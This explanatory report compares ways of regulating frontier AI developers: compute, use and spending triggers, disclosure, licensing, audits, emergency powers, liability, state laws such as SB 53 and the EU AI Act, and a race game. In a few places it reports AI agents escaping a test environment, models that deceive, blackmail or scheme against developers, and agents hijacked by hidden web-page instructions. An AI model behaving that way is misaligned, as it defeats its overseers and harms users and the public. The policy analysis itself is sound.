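# Regulating the AI Industry as a Whole or Firm by Firm, Before or After Harm

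## What are the choices in regulating AI developers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which today are the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies can afford to build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of these systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of companies building them, the frontier developers, at five to ten in the United States. The debate over regulating them concerns a few very large harms. A model might carry out large-scale cyberattacks or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its developers might also lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they fail to stop it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed such dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but thought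 it unclear whether models would ever tend to evade human control. That danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a supposedly closed environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's online platform. OpenAI found out only days afterwards, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five developers.

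Most AI legislation is not about regulating frontier AI developers. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision software, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Only three states had laws on frontier developers' safety plans by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

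Lawmakers use different terms for the AI models they want to regulate. A US executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cautions that the terms are not synonyms. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute, which needs a clearer test of whom it covers.

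### Industry or firm

Deciding whether to regulate the AI industry as a whole or firm by firm involves three questions: what makes a developer subject to a law, whether the government acts by general rule or by an order to one company, and whether a limit applies to each firm's conduct or to all firms' progress together.

Whom a law covers depends on its trigger, the fact that makes its duties apply. In model-based regulation, the trigger is a property of an AI model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. The law sets a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and covers the developer of any model above it. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Use-based regulation is triggered by what somebody does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or deciding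 on loans, so it reaches far beyond developers. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from distributors of AI systems and from the businesses using them, except small ones. In entity-based regulation, the trigger is a property of the company, such as its annual research spending.

The trigger determines only who the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity triggers, but they point out that a statute could use a model-based trigger and still regulate the company's risky activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any one model, such as how it vets new employees or guards its algorithmic secrets. A law can also combine the two kinds of trigger. ARI would cover a developer only if it has both begun training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

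Governments can also choose between general rules and firm-specific orders. A general rule is a legal duty that binds every company meeting a stated condition, while a firm-specific order is a government decision addressed to one named company. Entity-based regulation is a general rule, although its name may suggest otherwise. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Suppose six companies meet that condition when the law takes effect. The statute doesn't name them, and a seventh company that budgets $1.5 billion for such development that year comes under the same duties. A company that spends only $400 million two years in a row is no longer covered. No official has to make a decision about either company. American financial regulation often works like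 this, with general requirements that vary by the size of the institution.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that the US government sent in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) identified the sender as the Commerce Department. The letter set no condition that another company could meet or avoid.

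Companies have a stake in whether rules cover the whole industry or a single firm. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman replied that OpenAI wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. As a defendant, OpenAI has obvious reasons to take this position, but they don't make it wrong.

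A law that requires every AI developer to test its models before release can still leave companies racing each other, because each can pass the test and then go as fast as it likes. A joint limit restricts the pace or scale of development for all frontier developers at once, whether they agree to it or governments impose it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

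On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but an endorsement does not itself limit development. Huamani and Chan observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it chose, yet the industry's proposals depend on rivals' cooperation and, to an extent, on government regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

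### Before harm or after it

Regulation before harm, which lawyers call *ex ante*, imposes duties whether or not anyone has been hurt. Liability after harm, or *ex post*, means payment or punishment for damage done. Many policies combine the two.

Disclosure is the lightest of the duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The framework comes before harm, while an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, though not necessarily after anyone has been hurt. A company that ignores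 these duties faces civil penalties, which are also regulation before harm because they punish the breach of a duty whether or not anyone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act imposes largely similar requirements. Congress could preempt both laws, meaning replace them with a federal one, or preempt them only in part. Under ARI's proposal for partial preemption, a company that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equal or weaker state rule, but states could still set stricter rules.

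Disclosure doesn't establish whether the published plan is any good. ARI complained in July 2026 that no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Testing and audits are meant to close that gap by having someone other than the developer check. In ARI's design, government examiners would check whether a company follows its own framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). A company that faithfully followed a weak plan would pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check.

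All of this happens before harm occurs, but a bad test result changes little unless somebody can act on it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe.

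A testing rule with a power to block is close to a licence, which a company must obtain from an agency before it may proceed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023. In testimony quoted by Brookings, a Washington think tank, he proposed that a new federal body license any AI project past "a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence. A regulator grants a licence before harm occurs and can withdraw it in response to harm. The same year, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. When an industry asks for its own regulator, it also raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Established companies might help to write licence conditions that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

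Emergency powers are for unforeseen dangers that the ordinary rules do not address. In ARI's version, named senior officials could halt the development or release of a system, or recall one already in service, if it risked causing severe harm or had caused it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This approach combines a general rule with a firm-specific order, because the statute sets the conditions for all companies and an official then applies them to one. Officials could use the power before or after harm occurs.

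Tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, applies after someone is harmed. The injured person can sue and collect money if the court agrees. LawAI nonetheless counts tort liability as partly preventive, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it.

Criminal penalties can also apply before or after harm, with fines or prison in place of compensation. Existing criminal law already covers some harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud. A legislature could also make it a crime to break a safety duty, for example by releasing a model without the required tests. Prosecutors could then act before anyone is hurt.

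Lawsuits can also seek to prevent future harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 under California's law against unfair business practices. Citing past incidents and the potential for future harm, they asked for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing their most advanced models further. According to Hindustan Times, eight states that sued OpenAI in October want both financial penalties for harm they say ChatGPT has already done to users and an order against building self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

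Five instruments from the American debate compare as follows.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency law: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Every large frontier developer, each for its own conduct | Before harm, with incident reports afterwards |
| Licence: Altman's proposal of 2023, not enacted | Every developer above a set level of capability | Before harm; withdrawal can follow a failure |
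| Lawsuit: the nonprofits' case of November 2026 | The five developers named as defendants, if the court grants the order | After the first incidents, to prevent worse |
| Order to one company: the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently before harm; the letter gave no details |
| Agreed slowdown: the idea that four laboratories endorsed in September 2026 | All frontier developers together, once they agree on terms | Before harm |

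Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate choice from whether it covers the whole industry or single firms, and whether it applies before or after harm. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December 2026 they agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An audit law could require the same steps of the same companies, also before any harm, but a company that misses a deadline under the accord has not broken a law.

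## Should a law cover models, uses or companies?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large companies, because the two usual triggers, models and uses, both fail. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published their paper in July 2025. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office. Their example of regulating models is California's vetoed SB 1047, and their example of regulating uses is Texas's HB 1709. They leave open how strict the law should be. It could require anything from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo.

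### Why computing power is a poor guide

SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was a proxy for risk. No research had found that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies, which are common in law, but they think this one is bad. Their main evidence is OpenAI's September 2024 release, which came in the same month as the veto.

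The new model, o1, was smaller than many people had predicted. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than any other frontier model in mathematics and in programming, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in both. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, although outsiders don't know how much computation either model took.

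o1 also did better the longer it ran on a question. That makes inference compute, the computation spent on running a model, a source of capability in its own right, and a line drawn at training compute takes no account of it. Google, DeepSeek and nearly every other frontier company soon copied the method.

o1-mini's results are weak evidence of danger, since the model was strong at mathematics and code, and the paper claims only that models like it may have "somewhat dangerous capabilities". But they are good evidence against using training compute as a proxy, because if a small model can overtake larger ones, compute no longer reliably shows which models are at the frontier.

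Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on how to define frontier AI, saw advantages in compute thresholds but doubted that compute would be a sufficient measure on its own for long. They pointed out that among models of the same type, capability closely tracks training compute. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But Toner and Fist expected methods to change and companies to find creative ways to account for their computation, much as people split up large transactions because American financial institutions must report those above $10,000.

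*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traced the problem to a change in how companies improve their models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing. For years, more pretraining reliably produced better models, so regulators could watch the few companies buying huge numbers of chips. By early 2025, several of those companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, though Caputo noted that researchers disagreed about whether the method had reached its limit. If progress comes from elsewhere, regulators can no longer find the most capable models by watching pretraining.

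Once lawmakers agree on a compute threshold, they still have to agree on which compute counts towards it. When such thresholds were new, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99 percent of the compute used to train a model. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of post-training, the later stage that refines the model's behaviour, at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ for pretraining and 0.15 × 10²⁶ for post-training. The model exceeds the threshold only if post-training counts. The same problem arises if the company does almost no post-training but the run crashes and it has to repeat 0.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work from an earlier checkpoint, because the total then depends on whether the lost work counts.

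Ball and Ramakrishnan ask the same about the computation used to generate artificial training data, about techniques that a company tries and abandons, and about models that go on learning after release. A harder case is a company that uses a model above the line to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor with much less computation. The successor might be more dangerous than the first model and still fall below the line, unless the law somehow takes the first model into account.

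Each of these questions has several defensible answers. States might choose different ones, so a model could be covered by one state's law but not by a similar law in a neighboring state. Companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to audit their training records, which would be expensive and make no one safer.

A fixed computation threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computation gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold, including models well behind the frontier, and a regulator with few experts has less time for each one. A late amendment to SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. An agency could instead keep adjusting the threshold, but each time it would face the same questions about how to count computation.

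A law could apply directly to models with dangerous properties, such as a consistent tendency to deceive, instead of relying on proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts don't yet agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them, especially while a model is still in training. Developers would also have a reason to run fewer tests, since discovering that a model deceives people would bring them under the law. The public depends on those tests for much of what it knows about the risks.

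### Rules for uses

Texas legislators seriously considered HB 1709 until mid-March 2025, and at least a dozen states have seen bills with the same framework. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system making decisions that could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and education. The bill defined a decision broadly enough to include the small choices that lead to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an employer who advertises a vacancy on social media. Because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, the employer would plausibly need both documents just to post it. An employer who asked a chatbot to help write the job description would conceivably need them too.

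Many users of AI couldn't answer the technical questions that such documents raise. Some would give up on AI, and others would leave all decisions about it to senior management. Leaving those decisions to senior management tends to slow the spread of a technology with many possible uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of new technologies often come more from their spread than from the original invention.

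The job advertisement example counts against only one definition, and a bill limited to the final decision to hire or lend would avoid the problem. The objection about timing is stronger. If a model learns during training to deceive people, an employer who later uses it can generally do little to detect or correct this. The user may even be the victim, as when a system blackmails or defrauds the person it works for. Legislators would also have to predict which uses will be risky before anyone can predict what the systems will be able to do.

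A law could still regulate particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it might be reasonable to require a bank or insurer to assess a system that decides on loans or health claims. But when a model is dangerous before anyone uses it, a rule about uses applies too late, and it binds the user instead of the developer.

### Risks that belong to no model

Some dangers don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as a training method that makes models far more capable, and use it to build a powerful model. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company might quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such things. Rules about how a company handles its models would not cover any of these dangers.

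Risks can also come from combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Together the two might do what neither could do alone. Or a company might run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any compute threshold. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's test environment, which supports the point that the number of agents matters but is not evidence that small models could have done the same.

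The paper then compares drug regulation with bank regulation. American law regulates drugs product by product. A drug takes years to develop, the process changes little from year to year, and the manufacturer can do hardly anything to make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. The law often regulates banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider frontier AI closer to banking. People keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and someone can hide instructions on a web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it, so the company has to keep monitoring its models after release.

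That comparison suits a model that the company runs on its own computers, but it works less well for an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. After publication, the developer can't monitor how people use the copies or fix every copy, and in that respect the model is more like the pill.

The sample clause, which sets a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on covered AI research and development, is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or combine several tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a threshold to need adjusting much less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do and legislators without technical training can follow the changes.

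A law that covered companies would also not need to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a duty to report on each new one could lead to disputes about which models count as new. A covered company could instead report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to substantially increase the risk, regardless of what it called the product.

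Spending is also hard to count, a problem the paper does not discuss. The sample clause covers work on models meant to show abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A technology company with a large research budget would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments fit that description. Accountants handle such questions more often than they trace which earlier models a neural network was built from, but a company near the spending threshold would have the same reason to choose the answer that keeps it below.

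### What a spending line might miss

A company could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick in other areas of law. Courts can sometimes look past a company to its owners, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulation has tests for common control. They add that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

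The reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but the sample clause mentions only an "individual or entity", so a legislature would do well to add a rule on affiliates. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has one that combines the revenue of all companies under common control. Such a rule would help less where companies work together without one controlling the other, as a laboratory might with a minority investor.

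Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss most of the dangerous models. They argue that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own, such as advanced agents that scheme against their developers during training, and would still need a law designed for them. For everyone else, they suggest a separate company-based law, if the number of firms is manageable, and massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may use or possess a powerful model would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation among countries. They concede that a company trigger would not be enough and that they have no very good answer to AI behind the frontier.

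The timing of this problem is uncertain. Caputo, writing six months before the Carnegie paper, expected many more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining stopped being the main route to it. That would undermine the assumption that a law needs to cover only five to ten firms. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

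Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean either the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of risk. A model that was among the most advanced three years ago no longer fits the first definition, but it is as capable as it was then. A spending threshold is designed to identify the most advanced models, not every dangerous one, so a legislature that wants to cover every dangerous model needs a second instrument.

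Open-weight releases widen the gap in coverage. When a company above the spending line publishes a model, the law still covers the company but not the people who download and alter the model. If the publisher is also below the line, the law covers none of them. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a registry of frontier models, an idea she and two colleagues first put forward in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country and tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. The models wouldn't have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a recruit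 is allowed to work.

Because the duty falls on buyers too, it would reach foreign developers who want American customers. The government could also quickly halt a dangerous model's deployment by suspending its registration. The registry still needs a size threshold for models. Hadfield would set it just above the largest existing model because the government lacks knowledge of models beyond that size, and she doesn't claim that danger starts there. A cheap copy of a strong model would escape this threshold too. She sees it as a design question whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check its registration.

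### What the existing laws cover

The three American states with frontier AI laws use the same two tests. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union bases its test only on the model, not on the developer's revenue.

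| Law | Model test | Company test | Main duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Similar framework and reports, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
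| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Summer 2025 |

The American compute threshold matches the one in a rescinded Biden-era executive order, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In California, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including facts such as the model's intended uses. The developer must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within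 24 hours.

Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. They must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency reports and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

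SB 53 combines regulation of models with regulation of companies. A model test determines whether the law applies, a company test selects the developers with heavier duties, and several of those duties concern how the company is run. The company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff, how it governs itself, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But the framework applies only to the company's frontier models, so it need not cover a fleet of small models. It also need not cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a stolen training method, because a method is not a model weight.

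A revenue threshold covers different companies from a spending threshold. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion, sells nothing and plans to spend $2 billion this year on a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered at once by the $1 billion spending threshold. Under California's SB 53, it would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A supermarket chain that already had that much revenue and trained one such model would be a large frontier developer from the start. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amendments raised it, removed a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold.

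The statute requires only a yearly recommendation on whether to change its definitions, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as due for updating every year. The state's Department of Technology must make the first recommendation by January 2027, and the Legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it, and a compute count is weak on both points.

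New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, but lawmakers replaced this with California's tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

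The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts for officials but contains nothing about the model, so New York will have a register of companies, whereas Hadfield wants a register of models. The office in charge is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research. A large developer that breaks the reporting rules or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

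Illinois has gone further on outside checks. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether that framework is strict enough.

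The EU bases its rules on what a model can do. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

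A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation, according to the annex reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The third paragraph of the article, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, lets the Commission amend the thresholds through a delegated act.

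A capability test could discourage companies from testing their models. The compute presumption reduces that problem because a company whose model is above the threshold gains nothing by not testing it, but companies with models below the threshold still have an incentive to avoid testing. Caputo predicted that the presumption would matter more in practice than its wording suggests, because officials with limited staff need some cutoff to decide which models to examine. He also thought that regulators were probably relying on having only a few leading companies to watch. If so, the Commission applies a law about models partly by monitoring companies.

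### Four cases and three lines

Four invented cases show where the lines differ. A large company spends $6 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, has $20 billion in revenue and has trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same company offers a small model, trained separately with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that writes code as well as last year's largest model. A start-up with a budget of $40 million and revenue of $10 million has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on answers collected from a strong commercial model, and has published the weights. A private university spends $15 million on AI research, has trained a model with 10²³ FLOP and has $4 billion in revenue from fees, grants and a hospital.

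The combined test in the last column is California's.

| Case | $1 billion spending line | 10²⁶ FLOP line | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The giant's small model | Covered through the company | Not covered | Not covered |
| The start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The university | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

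The three lines differ only in how they treat the giant's small model. A spending trigger can extend the company's duties to everything it trains. The other two lines bring the giant under the law because of its largest model, but duties written like California's apply only to frontier models, so the giant could release the small one without a transparency report. That would change if the giant had made the small model by fine-tuning the large one, because SB 53 then adds the original training run to the count. The statute's definition doesn't mention computation used to generate training examples. If the giant moved the small model into a subsidiary with a budget of $30 million, a spending law would need a rule on affiliates to keep covering it.

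California's law needs its compute test as well as its revenue test, because on revenue alone the university would count as a large developer. If a donor gave it enough computing time for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would cross both the compute line and the combined line, and it would have the full duties of a large developer unless an exemption like New York's applied. It would stay below the spending line unless the law counted donated computing time as spending.

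The start-up is hard to cover with a threshold for spending or compute. Its model may be nearly as capable as the original and anyone can download it, but its spending is 4 percent of the spending threshold and its compute is 3 percent of the compute threshold. A legislature that lowered either threshold enough to cover the start-up would also cover many harmless firms. If the start-up had instead fine-tuned a downloaded model that somebody else had trained above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be unclear whether California's definitions covered it. The original training run counts towards the size of the model, but a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up has used very little.

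In the EU, the start-up's model would also fall below the 10²⁵ presumption threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities. Of the four laws, only the EU's can cover a model that is both cheap and dangerous, but officials must first find out that the model exists and what it can do.

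## Why might rules have to bind all developers at once?

Even if a spending threshold covered every large developer, they might still race one another. A company that slows down alone, by choice or because the government slows only that company, loses ground to its rivals, while the danger from those rivals remains. This matters because the leading companies are close. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So every company might prefer that the industry slow down and still refuse to go first.

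### A race between two companies

In an invented game, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each earns 5. A company that races alone takes customers from the other, so it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If both race, neither gets ahead and each earns 5 again. But each company that races also causes both an expected loss of 2, for example because an accident at either would turn the public against AI. The table gives what remains after these losses, with A's result first.

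| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the name that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave to the laboratories' situation. Amanda Askell and colleagues had earlier called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in a paper quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

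If the government imposes a fine of 1.5 on any company that races, racing against a careful company brings 4.5, which is less than the 5 for being careful. Racing against a racer brings −0.5, which is less than the 0 for being careful. Both companies are therefore careful, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 works, because a company gains only 1 by racing. If the fine applies only to A, however, A becomes careful and B goes on racing. B then earns 6 and A earns nothing, and a bigger fine on A wouldn't change B's choice.

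The one-sided fine still halves the expected loss to each company, from 4 to 2, and raises their combined earnings from 2 to 6. But B gets the whole benefit, and A is worse off than before. The game explains why a company won't slow down alone, but it doesn't show that slowing down alone makes the world more dangerous. That would be true only if the careful company did some good by staying near the front, such as safety research that nobody else would do.

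### Changing the assumptions

Whether the companies race depends on the size of the danger. If each racing company added an expected loss of 4 to both, a company racing alone would get 4, and neither would race. The threshold is a loss of 3, the amount a company gains in the market by racing. Executives who understood the game and raced anyway would have to think the danger to their own company was smaller than that. They might still expect terrible harm to other people, which the table leaves out. If every racing company also did 10 worth of damage to the public, the companies would make the same choices.

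Companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose they face it every year, and each is careful until the other races, then races forever. A company that races first gets 6 instead of 5 that year, then 1 instead of 5 in every later year. Being careful is the better choice as long as the company values next year's earnings at least a fifth as much as this year's. The two could then keep each other careful without a regulator, but only if each can see what the other is doing and both expect the contest to continue. A company that expected to win permanently, by building AI that improved itself faster than anyone could follow, would have little reason to fear retaliation.

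*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a winner-takes-all race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is level with a rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This suggests that it would be safer for inspectors to reveal whether companies keep to their safety rules than how close each one is to a breakthrough.

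The fine needed to deter racing also depends on how often inspectors catch it. If they catch a racing company only one time in four, the fine has to exceed 4 to deter as much as a fine of just over 1 that is always imposed.

### Companies that fail together

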